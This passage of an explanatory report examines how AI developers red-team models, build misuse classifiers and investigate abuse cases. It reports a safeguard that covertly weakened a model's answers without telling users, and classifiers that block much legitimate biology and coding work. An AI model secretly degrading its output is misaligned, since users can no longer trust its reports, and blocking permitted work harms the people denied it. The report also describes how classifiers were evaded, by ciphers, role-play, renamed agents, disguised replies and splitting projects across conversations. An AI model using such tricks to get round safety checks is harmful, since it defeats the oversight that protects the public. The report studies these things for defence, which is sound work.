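Success rates are still useful for detecting large differences. Wan and colleagues tried a second attack method, and every judge rated it at least 58 percentage points more successful than the first. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's jailbreak tests is also too wide for small errors by the judge to explain. But a difference of two or three points between models that different teams tested means very little. A red teamer who finds one working jailbreak for a dangerous request has shown that the weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

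### How instructions steer the search

Attackers receive instructions on what to look for before any judge sees a reply. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some named one risk, while others asked for any harmful behaviour.

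To see how much this matters, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022. They rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One model followed each version to attack five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all, and another model judged the replies.

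| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | 18.3% for a broad area of harm, 16.1% for a narrower one, 17.3% for one specific harm |
| Length | 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Examples | 21.7% with examples, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with definitions, 18.7% without |

The differences for length, examples and definitions call for some caution because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the area of harm and the level of detail. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so another feature of those originals might explain the result.

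The effect of detail varied a lot with the model and the harm. On GLM-5.2, the strongest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only about 5% when they asked for something narrower, such as how to make the poison ricin. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals. A company that told its red team to ask about ricin could therefore conclude that the model was well protected and miss the vaguer requests that get through.

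In their statistical model, changing the area of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. So what the red team looks for matters nearly as much as which model it tests. If a red team reports few problems in some area, readers need to see its instructions to judge whether the model is safe there or the team didn't look properly.

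All the attackers in this experiment were AI models, and people might react differently. But Anthropic's work with crowdworkers in 2022 suggests that instructions can steer people too. Anthropic asked them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and what they submitted mostly involved insults, violence and discrimination. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they wanted to leave room for creativity.

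### Does a more varied group find more?

If one set of instructions or one kind of attacker leaves gaps, an obvious remedy is to use a more varied group of people. They can vary in expertise, language, or background, such as nationality, religion, gender and life experience. These kinds of variety can have different effects, and a team can have one without the others. For example, five chemists from five countries may all miss the same fraud because they share the same expertise.

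Comparing individual success rates can understate the benefit of a mixed team. Suppose two chemists each find ten weaknesses in a model, but eight of them are the same, so the pair finds 12. If another chemist and a fraud investigator find only seven each, with one in common, they find 13. A proper test would give mixed and uniform teams the same amount of time and count the distinct weaknesses each team found. None of the exercises below did this.

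#### Expertise

Expertise helps in judging replies. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for bomb-making instructions, and the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge if the answers would work. Wan and colleagues noticed the same problem while labelling. A person who programs can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Automated judges don't remove the need for experts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated judges, and says that people would have been preferable but that some of the goals required specialists.

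It is less clear that experts find more weaknesses. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that domain experts might have tried the coding attacks that their crowdworkers missed, but did not test this. In Srivastava and colleagues' summary of its lessons, Microsoft argues for human judgement but does not compare varied teams with uniform ones.

Expertise can even narrow what a red team looks for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to base their attacks on that knowledge, which makes them predictable. Another had brought in psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. The psychologists knew their questionnaires well but did not foresee that people would get impatient or confused when an AI asked the questions. These are individual recollections,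 and the study did not measure whether varied teams found more problems.

#### Language

Language is the easiest kind of variety to test, because a red teamer can send the same request in several languages. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a set of Chinese tests called JailBench exposed serious weaknesses that English tests had missed. This is evidence that the language of a test matters, but not that a team needs Chinese speakers, since an attacking model can also write in Chinese. Somebody still has to check that the judge understands the replies.

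Many developers of automated attackers have not extended them beyond English. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, for example, did not deliberately train or evaluate its attacker in any other language.

Singapore's government tried a broader approach in late 2024, when it had people from nine Asian countries test models for cultural bias in English and in regional languages. The reasonable assumption was that local people would recognise stereotypes that outsiders miss. But language and background varied together, and there was no comparable team of outsiders, so the results can't show how much either one contributed.

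#### Background

Google DeepMind's STAR study (2024) came closest to measuring an effect of background. Its testers tried to get a chatbot to produce hateful or stereotyped replies about particular groups, and the researchers compared how members of those groups and other people judged the results. Group members were more likely to count a reply as breaking the rules. The study measured an effect on judging replies, not on finding new kinds of attack. It also concerned hate speech, where the judge's own experience is plainly relevant, and there is no reason to expect the same effect when people judge instructions for breaking into a computer.

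Anthropic surveyed 115 of its crowdworkers about their age, ethnicity, education and other characteristics. But it collected the data anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether people from different backgrounds attacked differently.

In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). A big public event brings in people a company would never think of hiring. But a large crowd would find more than a small team even if its members were all alike, and DEF CON did not compare its mixed crowd with a uniform one of the same size, so any benefit from the variety is an assumption.

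Developers have good grounds for testing in several languages and for having specialists, and sometimes members of the affected group, judge the model's replies. A mixed team plausibly finds more kinds of misuse, and the crowdworkers' failure to ask for code fits this idea, but nobody has properly tested it.

### When the company does not want to know

Even an ideal red team achieves little if its managers don't want it to find problems. Many of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had worked under pressure of this kind. Eleven said red teaming started only after the software had been built, when fixing a basic flaw would be expensive and could delay the launch. One recalled that by the fifth day of a test, the boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. Another broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and switched off its sensors. The company's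 leaders were furious and stopped the attacks.

Managers can also limit what a red team finds by how they define the job. A risk expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. This tests compliance with the list but would miss a romance scam, because its friendly messages contain no forbidden words. An engineer at an online shopping company explained that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it only wanted to avoid being the least.

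Neither a more varied team nor a better attacking model would fix any of this. Of 15 red teamers interviewed, 11 did not rely on automated tools, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. The interviews took place before GPT-Red, so these complaints may be out of date. The pressure to let the defenders win probably remains, because it comes from launch dates rather than the tools.

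Seventeen interviews can't show how common such pressure is, and companies elsewhere may behave differently. Still, a red team's published results depend partly on whether its employer allowed it to succeed, and outsiders can't tell that from the success rate alone.

### Testing a model, or the world it is used in

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost its original purpose. Armies and intelligence agencies used red teams to challenge plans and assumptions before acting on them, while AI companies mostly use them to look for flaws in a finished model. But much of the harm depends on who uses the model, what other software it is connected to, and what the people around it do. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work on the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement, and to include ethicists, policy experts and specialists in the field where people will use it.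 At the start, such a team might ask whether the product needs AI at all and how someone could use it to harm others. They assume mixed teams would do this better, but report no trial that tests this.

It helps to test models together with the systems around them. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose joining AI red teams with the older red teams that test computer security. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber teams had attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams had scanned the ordinary software around the model for weaknesses, though a real attacker would use whichever way in was easiest. For harms outside computing, Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting experts such as virologists for biological weapons and psychologists for harm to mental health.

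AI models and their software should be tested together because an attacker can combine flaws in both. Some specialists oppose merging AI red teaming with cybersecurity. They argue that AI differs so much from ordinary software that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Their argument has some merit, since engineers can often repair a software flaw with a small change to the code, while many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. But that difference calls for different repairs, not separate tests.

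Joint teams of people and machines should be good at finding ways around a model's safeguards, but they would do less about misuse that doesn't require getting around them. For example, a red team that tests a romance scam one message at a time will find nothing wrong, even after millions of messages, because each message looks friendly on its own.

Instead of testing single messages, a red team could rehearse a whole scam. Gressel and colleagues came close to this in their experiment on AI and human chat partners, which revealed more about the danger than many single-message refusal tests would have. But the experiment took a week and 22 volunteers, covered only one kind of misuse, and used a harmless request in place of the theft. Developers can run only a few such rehearsals before a launch, so they have to choose the scenarios well. To do that, they rely on the same threat models that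 red teaming is supposed to correct.

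## What classifiers can and cannot block

A classifier can check every conversation after a model launches, while red teams can test for only a few kinds of misuse beforehand. Anthropic has described in detail how it makes its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training starts from a list of written rules, so they are a good test of how much an automated safeguard depends on what its developers foresaw.

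### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built the original version like this:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in plain English. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. It permits high-school chemistry, household cleaners and fireworks.
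2. A model without refusal training wrote requests about each topic, with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Software translated and reworded these examples and disguised some of them as known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks.
4. The researchers trained two language models on the results, along with ordinary harmless conversations. One model scores the user's request and the other scores the reply.
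5. They chose the score above which the system blocks a conversation. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests.

The list of permitted topics helps the classifier learn what to allow, so that it blocks recipes for mustard gas but not recipes for mustard.

The model that monitors replies updates its score after every token and cuts the reply off once the score crosses the threshold. By then the user may have seen something useful. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the text shown before the cut was already harmful in 1.17% of attempts.

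A developer can train a classifier against a misuse that has never happened, because the developer only has to describe the misuse and a model writes the training examples.

### The 2025 results

The best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype covering all four kinds of weapon. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 people who actively took part spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the researchers claim only "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports that participants submitted showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

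But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have released it. Jailbreaks are much easier to block when a system can also refuse that much ordinary traffic.

In the exercise, far fewer attacks succeeded when classifiers were added to refusal training. In a sample of the participants' attacks, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the classifier for requests cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the one for replies cut it to 0.5%.

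Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation in which a novice completes each step 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their most successful attacker got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half. The novice then completes each step 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of the time. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% with an unguarded model (0.95¹⁰) to 7% with a guarded one (0.77¹⁰).

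The researchers offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that one failed step ends the project, but a real novice could ask again or look elsewhere.

The second system was practical enough to release, but it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, reports that the system cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

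The 3,000 hours of red teaming are therefore weak evidence about the practical system, because none of those attacks targeted it. In February 2025, Anthropic put a system for blocking chemical weapons questions online for a week and invited the public to break it. It held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people who had each passed at least one question had together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Successful tricks included ciphers, role-play, and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

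### The 2026 version

The older design scored requests and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways to exploit this. An attacker could make a request look harmless by scattering a forbidden question across pieces of code for the model to reassemble, or disguise the reply by getting the model to call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings".

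Disguises like these also make the model perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise but only to 49% with another. The researchers took this gap as a sign that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce performance less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that produced it. "Food flavorings" looks much more suspicious when the classifier can also see the message that sets up the code. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

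To reduce running costs, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a stronger one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier alone.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the guarded model's activations, the thousands of internal values it computes as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, *z*, which it converts to a probability of harm, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the researchers' example, a probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

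A probe that reacted to single tokens would cause constant false alarms, so the researchers trained it on the average score over 16 tokens. Suppose one alarming word in a history essay scores 8 and the 15 tokens around it score −4 each. The word's score alone corresponds to a 99.97% chance of harm, but the average is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%.

The researchers also adjusted the training so it didn't penalise the probe for rating the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also scores it, and the final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different errors.

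| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a strong one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does, which is the clearest improvement in the table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needs roughly 1% of the compute used to run the model, so it is now practical for developers to check every token of every reply.

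The new classifier design accounts for little of the reported drop in refusals. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the rebuilt older design refused only 0.073%. The original figure is also a weak baseline because it came from a small sample of conversations and covered different rules.

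The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker still. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but by chance they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is probably better, since it fixes a known weakness, but the counts alone don't prove it.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both use their models' internal activations in released products. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that checks every request for cybersecurity risks. OpenAI added classifiers based on activations for GPT-5.6.

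### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. They define this as a single attack that gets the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a field. The "serious" jailbreaks in the table answered more than five of the eight questions, so by this looser definition someone did find a universal jailbreak of the final system, in 30 hours.

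Even on the strict definition, the result leaves room for successful attacks. If they occur at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours or so. Fifteen people working full time would take about a week to put in that many hours. A hostile government could hire far more people, and they might be more skilled than the average bounty hunter. Participants in the bounty programme for the version with two separate classifiers also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

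In some ways the tests favoured attackers more than real life would. In the 2025 demo, an automatic grader marked whether participants' answers were good enough, while a real novice would have to find out by trying the recipe. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could investigate a user who kept triggering the classifiers.

The result is good evidence that finding a jailbreak that works for a whole weapons project now takes days of skilled work, rather than copying a phrase from a forum. It doesn't show how hard it is to extract a single dangerous answer, or to misuse the model in subjects the classifier doesn't cover.

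### Does a classifier catch only what its makers foresaw?

There is a simple argument that it does:

1. A classifier learns what to block from examples.
2. Its makers produce those examples from written rules.
3. They can write rules only for harms they have thought of.
4. So misuse that nobody thought of gets through.

The claims about examples and rules are true of Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' rules for the chemical weapons classifier list harmful requests that it should let through because they are unrelated to chemistry, including requests about phishing, ransomware, fake IDs and planning a school shooting. Other safeguards are supposed to deal with those, but the example shows that a classifier does not detect harm in general, so this one would let phishing requests through even if no other safeguard covered them.

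Rewriting a classifier's rules and retraining it can change what it blocks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules of the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, a deployed model, to describe harmless uses in detail. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the retrained version.

A rule can cover cases its author never imagined. For example, the chemical weapons rules forbid any conversation about producing any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents. This covers production methods nobody has invented yet, but not a new poison that is missing from the treaty's lists. The classifier might still flag a conversation about such a poison because it resembles the training examples, but developers can't rely on that.

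#### New disguises and new harms

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, some of them entirely new. The classifiers blocked over 95% of the attempts, partly because a request disguised in a new way often leads to a familiar kind of reply, which the classifier for replies can recognise. Larger classifiers also handled unfamiliar requests better.

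This test is strong evidence against the idea that developers must foresee every attack. But all the attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test shows that a classifier can recognise a forbidden subject disguised in a new way, not that it can recognise a new kind of harm.

While its detection focused on politics, OpenAI discovered that people were using GPT-3 for medical spam. Discovering this misuse doesn't show that classifiers can block what they weren't trained to detect. A classifier trained on political propaganda can't be expected to block an advertisement for miracle pills.

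Foresight matters less if developers can correct their mistakes quickly. Once someone notices a new misuse, the developer can add a rule, generate thousands of examples and retrain the classifier without waiting to collect real cases. Because someone has to notice the misuse first, this works well for spam, where early cases do little damage, but is less reassuring for weapons, where early cases could do much more.

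#### Blocking a whole subject

Developers can also compensate for poor foresight by blocking more requests, as Anthropic did when it broadly blocked biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5. By the launch in June 2026, the company was no longer sure that its existing classifiers, which blocked a narrow set of bioweapons questions, were enough. The model had become good at practical laboratory problems, and the company worried that well-resourced attackers would use it for risky research.

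A broad block on biology requests catches biological misuse that nobody has described. The less precisely a developer can describe dangerous requests, the more harmless work it has to block to be safe.

#### Projects in pieces

Some misuse gets past classifiers even though developers foresaw it. Suppose a criminal wants a program that spreads through a company's network, copies its files and encrypts them. IT departments have ordinary reasons to want software that does any one of these things, so the criminal can ask for the three parts in separate conversations, from separate accounts, and put them together offline.

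An exchange classifier doesn't solve this. It can catch a question scattered through one conversation, because the model has to reassemble the question to answer it. But the criminal's requests are in separate conversations, and the model never puts them together. Adding "ransomware" to the rules wouldn't help either, since none of the conversations mentions it.

Classifiers can miss a harmful project split across conversations because they have too little context for each decision, so the remedy is to examine conversations together. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It has not published how many split-up projects this has uncovered.

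#### Work that is both good and bad

Even if developers could foresee every misuse, they would still not know which dual-use requests to allow. Anthropic's biology post gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Another example is the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A developer could have a rule that describes this kind of work exactly and a classifier that recognises it every time, and still not know who is asking.

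Anthropic currently treats such work as dangerous. Even after the August changes, Fable 5 did not answer dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use it for research. Anthropic plans to give verified researchers wider access.

To block a misuse with a classifier, developers need to foresee its subject, but not the wording or trick an attacker will use. If they don't foresee the subject, the misuse gets through unless a broader block covers it. Foresight does little against dual-use work or projects split across conversations, because the text of a single conversation doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether the work is harmful.

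### Harmless work that gets blocked

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer rather than a refusal, and if the classifier works, the stronger model adds no danger. In cybersecurity tests that made no attempt to evade the classifiers, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

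In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. The average also hides how unevenly the safeguards affect users. A novelist might never notice them, while a toxicologist would lose the better model for most of a working day. Until the August update, many people who wanted help interpreting a lab result or understanding their symptoms lost it too.

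Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The safety margin is the set of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. It leaves room for error, because a request that gets past a classifier through a minor jailbreak is likely to be harmless anyway.

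Amazon researchers soon found such a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the U.S. government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If the tests are right, the classifier interrupts programmers more often to prevent something that people can do with other models.

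Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that deliberately weakened the model's answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and within a day or so it apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

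Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. That is a real advantage, but with a hidden safeguard users never know whether a bad answer is the model's best effort. Anthropic warned that the change might bring more false positives. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the new model's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

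OpenAI gave a similar warning before it released Astra. Axios reported that the company said Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or for unauthorised behaviour by the model. Such a mistake could slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

False alarms do more damage when a model works as an agent. A chat user can rephrase a blocked question in a few seconds, but an agent may have been working for hours when a classifier wrongly flags an action. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the flagged action, but for customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops.

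## What human threat analysts do

Threat analysts can use evidence that a single conversation does not contain, such as which other accounts a person runs and where the model's output ends up. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in its investigators' work: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, trying to work out who is responsible, banning the accounts, improving the safeguards and sharing what they learned.

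### A fake think tank

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), one such investigation began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. OpenAI does not say how it noticed the posts. A classifier's flag would reflect well on the company's automated safeguards, while an outside tip would suggest that they had missed the operation.

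The people behind the accounts wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Two of them worked on the same Telegram channel, Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). One had ChatGPT write posts for it in German, criticising Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The other made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels were doing. A request for a logo is harmless by itself, but it becomes evidence once an analyst finds the logo on a channel that another suspicious account is writing for.

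OpenAI's investigators had to look beyond the company's own records to find out what was wrong with the institute's website, because OpenAI's models had not written the articles there. They sampled 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to use that name, so somebody had probably written the text in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

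OpenAI concluded from this evidence that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it did not name an agency or company. It also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences. It said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. This caution seems right, since prompts in Russian are evidence of where someone comes from but not of who pays them.

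OpenAI judged this operation's effect using the Breakout Scale, which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread. Operations in Category One stay within a single community on a single platform. OpenAI put this operation at the low end of Category Three, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Most posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

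OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings, though its post mentions neither the sharing nor any classifier updates. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on academic research sites. The institute's website kept publishing, because a ChatGPT ban doesn't affect a website hosted elsewhere.

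Brandt also provides a partial outside check. The institute had listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed press coverage of the case but did not address UNICEF's denial. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the institute made false claims about itself, but not that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting it, because only OpenAI has the account records.

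Some of OpenAI's description is also open to interpretation. OpenAI says the institute's "sovereignty index" of countries is favourable to Russia. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) lists the United States first, with 650.9 out of 700, and Russia fourth, behind China and Switzerland. The bias is much easier to see in the institute's written reports, one of which describes France as a safe whose contents are being sold off.

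### Seven kinds of harm

In September 2026, Anthropic published a much broader set of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas:

- hacking
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons
- illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers on a huge scale to train a competing model

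Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This could mean that the safeguards on those models work, or that analysts are worse at catching people who get around them. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. This protected Fable, but the misuse continued on the other models.

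Anthropic says it explains how it found each influence operation, but the explanations are often thin. It found two of the nine operations through outside tips. Researchers at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a man producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to a Kenyan account producing fake grassroots posts in batches of 50. For the other seven, Anthropic credits only its "internal detections" or its investigations, so a reader can't tell how often software, rather than a person, raised the first alarm.

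#### How Anthropic estimates uplift

Anthropic estimates uplift from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. For speed, it describes an extortion group that went from one stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, it describes a lone French-speaking activist who tracked 42 targets in and around European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. Depth seems to mean how far an attacker gets into each target and how difficult the work is, though Anthropic does not define it precisely.

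These are judgements rather than measurements. Anthropic writes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. That is plausible, but Anthropic has no comparison group, just as it had none for its 832 banned accounts. Several of the hackers also used freely available attack software or other AI models, and could have relied on those more heavily if Claude had refused. The cases are good evidence that one person with AI can now do the work of a team, but weaker evidence of how much Claude added beyond what the alternatives offered.

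The hackers also did nothing fundamentally new. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, sums up the hacking cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic agrees that the hackers relied on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

In other areas, the estimated uplift is smaller. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with two of Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the models had mostly provided clerical help. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. Claude clearly sped up the programming, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours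 the group was asking Claude why.

Anthropic's ratings of influence operations also depend on judgement. The company put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, although it found no evidence that the videos had spread beyond the channels that posted them. It put an operation in Malaysia in Category Two because it found no evidence of a wider audience. By the definition OpenAI used for the fake think tank, the Bangladeshi operation probably belongs in Category Two too.

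### Cases that looked harmless up close

A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people users could meet. In two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and about 2.36 million messages. Users believed everyone on the apps was human and paid for coins to keep chatting. The studio also used real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make the video calls that Claude couldn't.

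Each of these chats looked like the ordinary role-play that many legitimate companion apps offer, and Anthropic found that neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. Analysts could see the fraud only by combining the chats with other evidence, such as documents describing a screen that appeared only while an app store was reviewing the app. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the studio.

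In another case, one account used Claude to write and rewrite political news for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Rewriting an article is a very ordinary request, and the decisive evidence came from outside Claude. Somebody in France had registered the websites within ten weeks of each other, and they all ran on the same hosting setup. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

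Anthropic found the account during an ongoing investigation into influence operations in the region, and traced it to a French advertising agency. The websites took different political sides in different countries, so Anthropic concluded that the agency was working for whoever paid. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but almost nobody seems to have read them.

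In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. The classifier blocked every related exchange, so an automated system could have closed the case at that point.

Anthropic's staff kept investigating because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. They discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic says the scientists in its biology cases may not have intended any harm, and the same research could help develop vaccines. Without the investigation,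 Anthropic would have known only that it had blocked some text, not that the people who wrote it could turn to another model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, and partners helped it take down the network that disguised the users' locations. The operator was back within days.

### Looking for misuse that nobody has described

All of these investigations needed a lead. To find misuse that no classifier is looking for, analysts need some way to survey ordinary traffic, and millions of messages a day are far too many to read. Anthropic's main tool for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe as a way of discovering "unknown unknowns". It works as follows:

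1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
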